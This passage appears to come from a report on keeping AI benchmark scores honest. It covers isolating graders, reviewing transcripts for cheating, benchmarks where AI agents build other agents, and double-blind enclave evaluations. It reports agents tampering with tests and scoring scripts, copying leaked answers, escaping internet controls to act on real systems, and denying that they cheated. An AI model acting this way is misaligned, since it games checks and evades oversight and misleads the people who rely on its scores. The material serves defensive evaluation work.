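SWE-bench Verified was among the nine, although CAISI had found successful cheating in only about 0.3% of its runs there. The two results are compatible because BenchJack measures what an attacker could do, while CAISI measured what five models had done. CAISI's low figure is weak evidence of how the next model will behave, and Fable 5's record on SWE-bench Pro shows how quickly agents can start using a loophole that earlier ones mostly left alone.

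### Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach

Wang and colleagues turned the eight classes into a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers. Six of the questions concern isolation, and each helps prevent a different kind of failure.

The most important rule is to run the scoring code outside the agent's machine. An agent that shares a machine with the grader may be able to change the grader or the score it records. In the refund test, the agent would have tools for lookups and payments, and the program that checks the database would run on a computer the agent cannot reach.

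Another rule is to keep reference answers and scoring criteria out of the agent's files so that it cannot copy them. Evaluators break this rule by accident. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution left in a configuration file, and the file histories in coding benchmarks also expose answers.

Test files and scoring scripts should be read-only for the agent so that it can't weaken a test to make its work pass, as the models on SWE-bench Verified tried to do. An agent that can read the tests can still write code that works only for the cases in them. The hidden checks that NIST recommends can help catch such code.

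The evaluator should also copy the agent's work out of its machine before inspecting it. If the grader opens the work where the agent left it, the grader relies on an environment the agent may have altered, and a program still running there could change the work during inspection. For refunds, the evaluator would stop the agent, copy the database, and compare the copy with the correct outcome. Software is harder to grade this way because the grader usually has to run the agent's code to see whether it works. The checklist has separate rules for software, which require the grader to treat the agent's output as data wherever it can and to run code only in a restricted environment.

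Another isolation rule is that the evaluator should verify before scoring that the scoring scripts are unchanged, which catches tampering that got past the other barriers. The last rule is that if the agent and the grader have to share a machine, the operating system's permissions should limit what the agent can read and write.

It is better to follow these rules from the start than to add them later. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair the benchmarks, and almost all the original attacks stopped working. When BenchJack attacked again, the repairs had cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Most of the others had risky basic designs, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair left fewer than 10% of tasks vulnerable, and none on WebArena and OSWorld, which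 test the use of websites and desktop computers. Anthropic's Claude Code did both the attacking and the repairing, so a different attacker might still succeed.

Luo and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they repaired individual tasks. Blocking the route an agent had used was not enough, because agents could still reach the same information another way. They now replay the old shortcut after each repair and then let agents try the task again from scratch. They also check that a legitimate solution still passes, since a repair can make a task impossible.

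Cheating through the internet is the hardest kind to prevent without making the test less realistic. CAISI decided to run coding tests fully offline and to allow only software installation and selected websites in hacking tests, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal hacking test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

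AISI had allowed internet access in order to measure what models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. Later that month, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unauthorised action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access for each test and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

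### What reviewers miss

An evaluator that cannot block every shortcut has to rely on reading transcripts, and AI reviewers are good at spotting known kinds of shortcut. Harbor's *rewardhackbench* contains 1,000 labelled Terminal-Bench 2 runs. The harness leaked information in 469 of them, and the model took a shortcut in 373. Given written criteria for these patterns, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini model missed one of the harness leaks and four of the shortcuts.

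Those results do not carry over to ordinary testing, where cheating may be rare. The reviewer wrongly flagged 2 of 158 runs (1.3%) in which the model had not taken a shortcut. If 3 in 1,000 runs involved cheating, as in CAISI's Cybench data, a reviewer with that error rate would catch all three but also raise about 13 false alarms, which is why CAISI still had people check the results.

New or well-hidden shortcuts are a bigger problem than false alarms. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript in their study had about 111. They added a simple program that searched for suspicious phrases and commands, had the reviewer reconsider the cases it had missed, and had a person settle the remaining disagreements.

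Adding a second reviewer model does not catch every error, because the two models sometimes make the same mistake. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had models from two different companies review the runs. The two models agreed on 93.6% of them. People then labelled a small set of mostly difficult cases. In the 23 of these where the models agreed, their verdict matched the human label 18 times.

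AISI also asked the tested models about cheating, but they did not reliably admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not dependable evidence either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which decides when to write out its reasoning, wrote none for 87% of its cheating actions.

### What counts as cheating

Some of the disagreement is about the rules and would remain even if reviewers caught everything. CAISI found that its instructions had been inconsistent. On CVE-Bench, it had told models not to look up additional details about the software flaw, but it thought they could reasonably download and inspect the program's source code, as human researchers do. It rewrote the rules to allow this and to state that an attack had to use the specified flaw. With the clearer rules, its AI reviewers raised fewer false alarms.

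Vague rules also distort comparisons between models. According to CAISI's *Background*, a loophole in effect penalises models that follow the intent of the instructions. Two evaluators can also run the same benchmark under different rules without knowing it. CAISI had to read other evaluators' published transcripts to learn that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access.

Auditors also differ on what counts as cheating. CAISI judges by the evaluator's intent, and AISI by the scope and rules of the task. Luo and colleagues also require evidence that the agent acted knowingly, and count other undeserved passes separately. Two of them independently labelled 39 runs and disagreed on whether the pass was legitimate in five, with the same person stricter each time. *BenchShield* (2026) notes that benchmarks differ on whether to count failed attempts to cheat, or honest solutions that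 follow an abandoned shortcut.

How evaluators count cheating can decide the result. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, because it removed all the data on several of the longest tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and relied on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

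## Tests in which an AI agent is the developer

The refund shop could also describe its business to a coding agent, which would write the instructions, tools and harness for a refund agent that serves customers. In a test of this arrangement, the evaluator scores the refund agent and credits the result to the coding agent.

Companies already give coding agents this kind of work, and in 2026 several groups published tests of how well the agents do it. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI builder a business's records, a client it can question and a limit on running costs, and requires it to build a complete customer-service agent. The benchmark then tests that agent on simulated customers the builder did not encounter.

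An AI agent acting as the developer can game a test much as a human team can, but the evaluator has far more control over the agent. When OpenAI had most of the FrontierMath problems, only a verbal agreement kept them out of training. An agent, by contrast, usually runs on the evaluator's computers, so the evaluator can decide which files and network addresses it can reach, record its commands, and switch it off before the test begins.

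### When the builder can edit the scoring code

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured what happens without that control. They had agents work on models for three tasks: judging credit risk, classifying small images, and deciding whether a text is positive or negative. The agent edits a folder of code that includes the scripts for training and scoring the model. It can therefore raise the score by improving the model, by rewriting the scoring script (tampering), or by letting the training script read the test data (leakage). To tell these apart, the researchers logged edits and file accesses and compared the reported score with one from a reference version of the scoring code.

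They tested four levels of protection with a scripted attacker that always attempts both tricks, a control that changes nothing, and two ordinary language-model agents asked only to improve the score.

| Protection | Scripted tampering | Scripted leakage | Ordinary agents' runs with successful tampering | Extra running time with ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always works | Always works | 50% | – |
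| A clean outside copy of the code calculates the score | Never works | Always works | 0% | About 25–31% |
| Training cannot read test data | Always works | Never works | 50% | A few percent |
| Both | Never works | Never works | 0% | About 25–31% |

Each protection blocked one route and left the other fully open. The ordinary agents never tried to read the test data, so only the outside copy of the scoring code made a difference with them. That protection also added more overhead, because these agents ran the evaluation repeatedly and each run needed the extra checks. In the control runs, the two protections together added only about 2% overhead.

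The 50% figure is a shaky estimate of how often agents tamper. The two language models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, were small and already old, and any edit to the scoring script counted as an attempt, even a clumsy one. The rate was the same for both models. One of the two ordinary agents may have edited the script every time and the other never, in which case the figure mostly reflects how the researchers set the agents up. The finding that the two protections cover different routes doesn't depend on this estimate.

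### Build, freeze and score

In the more recent tests, the builder develops the agent in one phase, and the evaluator then freezes it and scores it in a second phase, in which the builder has no part. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of this process for seven business tasks, including checking invoices, reviewing contracts and answering airline customers.

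During the build phase, four containers run side by side, each a closed-off environment on a computer with its own files. One holds the business's data and tools, one is the builder's workspace, one runs the built agent, and one runs a language model that plays the client. The client knows the business's rules but gives details only when the builder asks. Its documents are in its own container, so the builder cannot read them directly.

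The build environment contains only a subset of the data, with no record that any test case involves. In the invoice task, the subset also lacks every example of several kinds of fault, so the builder has to learn about those from the client. The builder's copy of the task description includes only items on an approved list. This is safer than deleting forbidden items because anything the evaluators forget to list stays out. A program then scans the copy for traces of test material and stops the run if it finds any.

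When the builder declares its agent finished, the evaluators' control program does the following in order:

1. It saves a copy of the builder's files.
2. It halts the builder's container.
3. It stops the simulated client.
4. It removes the build environment.
5. It starts the evaluation environment, which contains the full data.

The evaluation environment gets the same name and network address as the build environment, so the built agent can work in it without changes. The builder's container therefore has to be shut down before the evaluation environment starts. Otherwise, if the builder had left a program running in the background, that program could reach the test data at the address it was already using.

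One task, answering managers' questions from a database of customers and support cases, uses the same data in both phases. The answers are calculations over ordinary records, such as which region does best or how long cases take, so the evaluators hold back the questions instead of the data. A builder could calculate answers to likely questions in advance, but getting them right requires learning the business's definitions, which is much of the task. This setup still gives weaker evidence than the others because it doesn't show how the agent handles new records. Also, 30 of the 50 questions come from a public benchmark with published answers, which the builder's model may have been trained on.

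Before allowing any scored run, the researchers searched everything a builder could see for signs of leaks. People read the 348 hits and found no real leak. Some of the hits came from the phrase "ground truth", which many builders had used for their own test cases. The researchers also hid one log file from the builder because its name would have revealed that the client was a simulation.

Each model builds an agent from scratch three times, and the main score counts only the lowest of the three results on each test case. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 59.1% in Anthropic's coding harness. In the researchers' harness, with a tuning stage switched on, it scored 44.7% on this measure and 58.3% on a plain average, so a good part of the shortfall came from uneven results between builds.

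### A practice test and a locked test

AppSci-Bench builders have to write their own practice tests, whereas *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a practice test and withholds a second test. The builder has 12 or 24 hours to write a program that solves problems in one field, such as competition mathematics or software repair, using a language model that the evaluators supply. The builder works in one container. A second container stores the answers, runs the programs the builder submits, and reports which problems each program got right.

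Within its time limit, the builder may request any number of scores on a development split. The service that returns these scores also scores programs on the test split, but only if the request includes a secret code. The code is in the evaluators' checking script, which they copy into the builder's container after development time ends. As in AppSci-Bench, the protection therefore depends on timing, and a program left running in the container could in principle read the script when it arrives.

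The second container runs the builder's programs on the machine that stores the answers, a weakness that isolation rules are meant to avoid. While the researchers were developing the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex used the service's error messages to extract all 591 development questions in science, with their answers. The answers did not help on the test, which used questions from a different source.

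After each run, an AI auditor reads the builder's code and logs and looks for stored answers, forbidden models and systematic guessing. To check the auditor, Lu and colleagues set eight builders an impossible task by withholding access to the language model their programs needed. Seven broke the rules, and the auditor's verdict matched a person's in all eight cases. Eight cases are too few to show how often the auditor would miss a subtle violation. In the main experiment, it flagged five of 117 runs. The researchers kept those runs in the averages because, they report, the flagged behavior had not raised any of the five test scores.

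Only five of 39 combinations of model and field beat the human-built programs used for comparison, one of them by just 0.2 points. The number of scores a builder requested hardly predicted its test result. Builders that worked longer and left more time between requests did better, although this may only mean that stronger models work that way.

### Freezing the work and discarding failed runs

In *RecreationWorld* (2026), a framework from the Chinese company Alibaba, the builder gets a running application, such as a pedometer, and up to 20 hours to write a program that behaves the same way, but no score. The evaluators then replay hidden tests on the copy. On desktop computers and Android, they also have to hide the original's source code, because copying it would be the easiest way to pass.

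The builder has its own user account with few permissions, and on desktop computers network rules block nearly all connections except those to its language model. Before each run, a check under that account confirms that the builder cannot read the protected files and can write to its workspace. At the handover, the evaluators end all the builder's processes and freeze its files. If an isolation check fails, they declare the run invalid instead of scoring it, because a zero would penalise the builder for the evaluators' failure and a normal score might rest on files the builder should never have seen.

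The logs show why the evaluators rely on barriers instead of instructions. Builders repeatedly issued commands aimed at the internet or at protected files, and GLM-5.3 did so most often. The evaluators do not infer that any of these attempts succeeded, but they list remaining gaps. On Android, a builder could in principle recover the original application from the device, and the evaluators have not confirmed that the network is fully closed. For websites, they cannot hide the code that every browser receives, so they protect only the tests and cap the score at 10% when they detect direct copying. At least one disguised copy escaped detection.

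OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 58.1%, but only 2.8% of its copies passed every programmed test. The agents reproduced the look of an application better than its behaviour. For example, an Alibaba model's copy of an Android battery app passed all the visual checks but 55.1% of the programmed ones.

### How far development scores exceed test scores

Because the evaluator has both the development and the test scores, these tests can show how much of a builder's apparent progress is real. AppSci-Bench and *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) report both scores, while the Meta-Agent Challenge reports only test scores and RecreationWorld has no development score. *AgentSWE* gives builders a few example cases, freezes the finished agent and runs it on hidden cases.

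| Test | What the figures cover | In development | On hidden cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppSci-Bench | Average gain from tuning, 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8 | +16.9 points | +3.2 points |
| AgentSWE | Average gain from tuning an existing agent | +13.1 points | +1.8 points |
| AgentSWE | New agents that scored at least 90 in development, 11 runs | 90 or more | 9.9 |
| AgentSWE | New agents with more time per case, ten tasks | 70.3 | 31.5 |

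Overfitting is only part of the cause of the worst-looking drop, from 90 to 9.9. Builders saw two example cases per task, while the six hidden cases also covered requirements that the written task stated but the examples left out. Many of the new agents also didn't work. Across all builders, 58% of the hidden runs that the researchers traced failed basic validity checks, nearly always because the agent stopped with an error or ran out of time.

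The tuning figures from AgentSWE are cleaner evidence, because the development and hidden cases came from the same pool. Some of the gap between development and hidden scores is luck, since the evaluators freeze the version with the best development score, much as Meta could pick the best of 27 variants on Chatbot Arena. But builders also fitted their agents to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 tuning runs. On one benchmark, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek built agents that sorted tasks by keyword and attached instructions written for the categories the models had seen. These agents gained 8.1 and 59.4 points in development, but both lost about 15 points on the hidden cases.

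In AppSci-Bench, the AI builders wrote their own practice tests and made them too easy. The tests had a median of 7.5 cases, and 65% of builds reached a nearly perfect score on them, after 2.5 rounds on average. When Opus 4.8's scores on its own tests and on the hidden tests both changed, they moved in the same direction 10 times out of 11. The practice tests therefore gave some indication of whether a change helped, but they greatly overstated how much. Switching the tuning stage on or off made no detectable difference to the hidden scores of the three models compared.

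*Singularity-Bench* (2026) goes further. Its builders train models and write harnesses without internet access, and the evaluation benchmarks are hidden, so they also depend on their own tests. This is realistic, but giving builders a few examples can help a great deal. In a small AgentSWE experiment with two tasks, hidden scores were about 30 points higher with two example cases than with none, while four examples were no better than two. Evaluators can supply examples with little downside as long as the hidden cases stay separate, because a builder that merely fits the examples gains nothing on the hidden score.

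### Rules for people and rules for programs

An evaluator could apply much of the two-phase design to a human team. The team can work with a reduced share of the data and hand over a fixed version of its software to be scored on someone else's computers. Srivastava and colleagues did this when two people attempted each AppSci-Bench task. The participants questioned the same simulated client, used the same build environment and submitted their agents to the same evaluation. They had a soft limit of four hours and an AI coding assistant. They averaged about 58% over the seven tasks, compared with 54% for successful builds by Opus 4.8.

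The evaluators enforced the rules differently for the participants and the builder. They told the participants not to look at the benchmark's code, whereas the builder's container did not include it. Halting a program also ends its work and leaves only the files the evaluators saved, but a person who stops working still remembers the task and can keep thinking about it.

Memory matters most when an evaluator repeats a test. An AI builder can start three times from the same blank state, which makes the lowest-of-three score possible, whereas a person's second attempt would benefit from the first. Under RecreationWorld's rule on failed isolation, evaluators can discard a builder's run and start a fresh one. An engineer who had seen the hidden tests would remember them, so the evaluators would need new tests or a different engineer. For the same reason, a program that never receives its scores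 can face the same hidden cases many times, while evaluators usually have to limit how often a human team may submit.

These advantages apply only within a run. The companies that train the builders' models can read the published results and adjust their next models. They may be able to read the tests too, because the AgentSWE and RecreationWorld researchers have released their hidden cases. A later model could be trained on these cases, and halting its container would not remove what it had learned. RecreationWorld's researchers checked whether builders had memorised the original applications and found that, after filtering out standard code, no copy shared more than 3.2% of its original's lines. Their method compares exact lines, so it would miss code that a model had remembered and reworded.

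The evaluator also has to run the builder. If the refund shop buys an agent that a supplier's coding agent built on the supplier's own computers, an evaluator can freeze and score the finished agent but cannot check what the coding agent read while building it.

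## The double-blind pilot of 2026: hiding the test from the developer and the model from the evaluator

Evaluators can restrict an AI builder because it runs on their own computers. A commercial model usually runs on its developer's computers, so evaluators have to send their questions there or persuade the developer to hand over the model. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that avoided both. Outside evaluators tested a Gemini model on questions that Google could not see, and the evaluators never saw the model. The partners call this a double-blind evaluation.

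### The questions or the weights

Encryption protects the questions on their way to the developer's servers, but the servers must decrypt them before the model can process them. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of papers that had tested OpenAI's models. In 42% of them, the researchers may have passed test data to the company under terms that let it train on the text. The review counted 4.7 million test cases from 263 benchmarks.

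The alternative is to give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. With an open-weight model, the evaluator downloads them and runs the test privately. Developers of closed models refuse because the weights cost a lot to produce, a competitor could copy them, and others could misuse them. In *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the pilot, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights in order to protect a benchmark.

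Most evaluators rely on the developer's promise not to store the test questions (known as zero logging) or not to train on them, as OpenAI promised verbally for FrontierMath. Even an honest company can break such a promise by accident, for example if a debugging tool keeps copies of recent messages. Once test questions are mixed in with ordinary users' messages, the developer will find it hard to pick them out before training. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer kept its promise, so they have reason to doubt honest developers' scores too.

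NIST's sequestered-data programme instead puts an organisation that both sides trust between them. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, some participants contribute datasets and others submit models. NIST then reports how the models perform and keeps the data out of anyone's training. This arrangement depends on both sides' trust in NIST and its security. The pilot's designers wanted to achieve the same thing without a trusted intermediary.

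### Inside a secure enclave

A cloud company that rents out a computer could read the customer's data, or it could run a different program from the one the customer ordered and send back invented results. A secure enclave reduces both risks through features that the manufacturer builds into the chip.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to calculate a private key, which never leaves the chip, and a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to verify signatures the chip makes with its private key, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that authenticate each chip's public key. A valid signature therefore shows that a statement came from a genuine chip.

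The chip creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. It uses this key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in working memory, and software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. The cloud company's staff control the rest of the machine, but if they copied the memory or removed the disk, they would get only encrypted data.

The customer also needs to know which software is running, and the chip uses hashes to identify it. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the hash. As the enclave starts, each layer of software, from the firmware through the operating system to the application, measures the next by calculating its hash before handing over control. The chip signs the list of hashes, and this signed list is the attestation.

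A hash by itself shows only that some fixed file is running. The software's makers can let others check what is in that file by publishing the source code and using a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the code gets an identical file. An evaluator can then read the code, build it and compare hashes, or leave that to someone it trusts. If the file has been swapped for a different one, a single published mismatch from anyone who rebuilds the software is enough to expose it.

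Before sending any questions, the evaluator checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the hashes match. The evaluator also checks that the attestation contains a random number the evaluator has just chosen, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. The attestation includes a public key that the enclave created when it started, which ties the encrypted connection to the software the evaluator checked.

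The lowest layers are the manufacturer's closed-source firmware, so users have to trust the manufacturer for those. Every customer gets the same firmware, which at least means a cloud company cannot use it to target one evaluator.

An enclave with valid attestation can still run unsafe software. If the approved operating system allows remote login, an administrator can log in after the chip has signed the hashes and change the code. If an approved program is written to send data elsewhere, the enclave will send it. Enclave software therefore has to have remote login, keyboard and screen switched off, and outgoing messages tightly limited.

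### Two owners, one enclave

The enclave described so far protects one customer from a cloud company, but a double-blind evaluation has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues introduce this problem with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both millionaires check the attestation, send in their numbers and learn only who is richer.

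A real evaluation is harder because the code may also be secret. The developer's inference code, which calculates an answer from the weights and the question, can contain trade secrets, and so can the evaluator's grading code. If each side has to read all the code before trusting it, neither can keep its own code secret.

The pilot's designers observed that even secret code is built from elementary steps, such as adding two tables of numbers, that come from public libraries. A developer can therefore black out parts of its code if a checking tool confirms to the evaluator that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can black out its own code on the same terms.

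PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined, carries out the procedure:

1. The developer gathers the weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers the questions and evaluation code, and they confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege.
3. Each side requests the attestation and checks it.
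4. If their code has to fit closely together, each side can upload a mock version of its secret, such as a fake model or invented questions in the real format. The other side writes and tests its code against the mock. With a standard interface, they can skip this step.
5. Each side uploads its real model or questions, along with its code and any redactions.
6. Each side reviews the other's redacted code, sees confirmation that the hidden parts use only listed functions, and approves or refuses.
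7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one side or both, as agreed beforehand.

In the general design, only aggregate scores leave the enclave, which then shuts down. In the refund test, the evaluator would learn that the agent got 70 of 100 tasks right. The developer would learn the same number or nothing, and could not look up individual tasks.

### Trials before 2026

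Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research had already built TRUCE, a platform that supported five arrangements for private testing, one of which used an enclave. Three of the others require trust in the developer, the evaluator or a third party. The fifth uses only cryptography. The two sides' computers exchange scrambled messages to calculate the result together, and neither side learns the other's data. The researchers timed several models on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models.

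| Model | Ordinary GPU | GPU in an enclave | Cryptography alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (short texts) | 1.37 | 1.61 | 1,322 |
| VGG16 (images) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 329 |
| Airavata (Hindi language model) | 8.32 | 8.45 | 12,157 |
| Llama 2 7B (language model) | 52.98 | 53.54 | 12,269 |

The figures are in milliseconds per test case. The enclave added 1% to 2% to the running time of the two larger language models. It added 18% for the small BERT model, probably because moving encrypted data takes a fixed amount of time, which is a larger share of the total when each calculation is short. Cryptography alone removes the need to trust a chip maker, but it made Llama 2 about 230 times slower. At these rates, a test of 5,153 cases would take under five minutes in an enclave but more than 17 hours with cryptography alone, with the two computers exchanging about 199,000 gigabytes.

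*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to solve a different problem. A developer can get a good score with one model and sell another, as happened with Llama 4. In this design, the enclave signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model and the test, and publishes it in a public log. Customers who later use the model, also in an enclave, can check that it is the one that was tested.

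Their prototype ran on Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU. It produced fewer than 2 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and each token cost about 48 times as much. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which lowered its score on MMLU, the exam-style test. It scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU.

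*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first joint trial of the procedure, run in 2024 by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for one of Anthropic's own, and five questions from a public biology set stood in for the institute's secret data. The enclave had an Nvidia H100 GPU and ran in Microsoft's cloud. With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent waiting for the machine, so people's work took most of the time even in a toy example.

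The trial protected less than a real evaluation would need. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, although it could not see the questions. The model's design was also visible, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for a commercial model. Both the model and the questions were public, so the trial put no real secrets at risk.

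### Gemini and the unreleased questions

In the 2026 pilot, both the model and the questions were actually confidential. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first double-blind test of a proprietary model of the "frontier class". The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from a 2025 generation. It ran in Google's cloud on a machine with a single Nvidia H100 GPU and an Intel processor that encrypts the enclave's memory.

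The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) went first. Its questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The benchmark has 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) describes how the consortium keeps further sets in reserve to replace prompts as they become less useful for testing. The pilot used reserve prompts that no model had ever processed, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff then decrypted the model's answers and judged them.

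The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses in either test, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

The technical report includes neither scores nor the number of prompts the evaluators used. The team did not measure the overhead, and the report's figure of less than 5% comes from a 2023 Nvidia article. The pilot therefore provides no evidence about how safe Gemini is or how much slower a large test would be. It is evidence that a large company's lawyers and security staff will let a commercial model into such an enclave, and that evaluators will entrust the enclave with unused questions.

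AVERI also received the model's full answers, whereas the general design provides only aggregate scores. Full answers suit a safety test, where someone has to judge each one, and any paying customer can see a model's answers anyway.

### What the evaluators still had to trust

An enclave protects its user as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not work together against that user. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer being tested. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge requires more trust in Google.

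The team also could not fully apply its rule about hidden code. Running Gemini with only public building blocks would have taken too much engineering work, so some of Google's code remained closed to inspection and outside the list of permitted functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The source code of the enclave's operating system is open, but each build includes private signing keys, so outsiders cannot reproduce a build exactly and have to rely on published reference values.

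These gaps matter most if Google is dishonest. The usual accidents, such as a logging system that stores prompts until someone trains on them, are much less likely in a separate enclave. The software serving the model communicated through a channel that works only within one machine, but code that nobody outside Google had read could in principle have opened another. The phrase "cryptographic guarantees" in the report describes the design better than this first use of it. The roles were better separated in 2024, when Microsoft supplied the cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia verified the attestation. Testing a Gemini model in another company's cloud would remove part of the problem.

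The test still depends on trusting the chip makers. If a chip's secret numbers leak, or a manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, an attacker could forge attestations. Researchers have already published several attacks on enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But that weakens secrecy, because a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could expose the questions and the weights.

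Attestation covers the software in the enclave, but the developer uploads the weights separately. None of the seven steps checks that these are the weights Google's customers use, so the evaluators had to trust Google on this. *Attestable Audits* describes a way to link a score to a product, which would close this gap if the company also served its customers from enclaves and customers checked that link.

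An enclave also cannot undo earlier exposure. If a question has already leaked, through a data supplier or an earlier test, the model may have learned it. Using prompts that no model had processed was a sensible precaution. MLCommons had bound its data suppliers to secrecy and had not shared the prompts widely within its working groups, though this again relies on promises. Developers can also learn what the hidden questions are like from public examples. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts beside the 12,000 in the official test. A model tuned on the public prompts may do better on the hidden ones without becoming equally safe elsewhere.

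Secrecy makes it harder to find out whether a test is any good. Rajore and colleagues propose that an auditor inspect a random sample of the questions. If 100 randomly chosen questions all pass, the auditor can conclude that at least 95% of the test is sound, because a test with more than 5% bad questions would pass less than 0.6% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times). To stop the owner from swapping in better questions, the owner first gives the auditor a cryptographic commitment to every question, which keeps the question hidden but prevents anyone from changing it. An enclave can then check that the evaluation uses the same questions.

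This catches faults visible in a single question, if the auditor recognises them. A set of sound questions can still be a poor sample of what customers ask, and hiding the questions does not make it more representative. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings tested.

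### Would an agent test fit?

The report on the pilot mentions prompts and answers but no tools. An agent test would need more inside the enclave. For the refund agent, that includes the copy of the order database, the harness, the grader and the second AI model that plays the customers. All of this could run in a protected machine, but both sides would have to approve much more code.

Hidden code is a particular problem when testing agents. The list of permitted functions suits a model's arithmetic, but an agent's harness starts programs, edits files and opens connections, and a list that allowed all this would protect very little. The developer could publish its harness, or both sides could agree on an outer layer that blocks all traffic leaving the enclave, whatever the harness does. Neither arrangement works for tests that need the live internet, because an agent that searched for a task's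 wording would send the question outside the enclave.

Evaluators also need the transcripts, because aggregate scores would hide the kinds of cheating that CAISI and AISI found by reading them. The pilot suggests that a developer may release full answers to the evaluator. It may be less willing to release an agent's whole working record, which would include the agent's reasoning and show how it uses a secret harness. An Anthropic researcher found faults in CORE-Bench's grader, but a developer in a double-blind test could not do the same, so someone else would also have to check the grader.

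Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with agents, because a model that altered its harness, weights or sandbox would change the hash and halt the enclave. But the mechanism they describe measures software as it loads, and their own example of an administrator who logs in later shows that code can change afterward. An agent also changes files as part of its normal work, so a further check would have to distinguish permitted changes from tampering. For now, evaluators would need to separate the agent from the grader inside an enclave just as they would outside it.

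Model size is another obstacle. Flash-Lite ran on one GPU, but the largest models need many, and the machines would have to exchange data over encrypted connections. The team behind the 2024 trial warned that the timing of this traffic could reveal secrets about the model, a problem that was still unsolved. Beers and Toner were more optimistic, writing that large models would take significant engineering but that the basic research was done. Neither trial tested a model that needed more than one GPU.

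Long runs look more manageable. If the enclave adds 1% or 2%, a 20-hour task takes less than half an hour longer. But agents make many short calls to a model, and the BERT figure suggests that the enclave could slow short calculations by a larger percentage. Cryptography without an enclave is currently impractical, because a 230-fold slowdown would turn 20 hours of model computation into more than six months.

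### Scores still carry information

An enclave keeps the questions from leaking, but it doesn't prevent adaptive reuse, which requires only the scores. Repeated testing is part of ordinary safety work. AVERI's Patricia Paskov, who co-wrote the pilot's report, described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before a company decides on a release.

Picking the best of many versions would inflate a safety score, just as it inflates a score on Chatbot Arena. If 20 versions each have a true failure rate of 5% on 1,000 hidden prompts, and the failures are independent, the version with the fewest failures will fail on about 38 prompts on average instead of 50. Its measured failure rate would then be about a quarter lower than its true rate.

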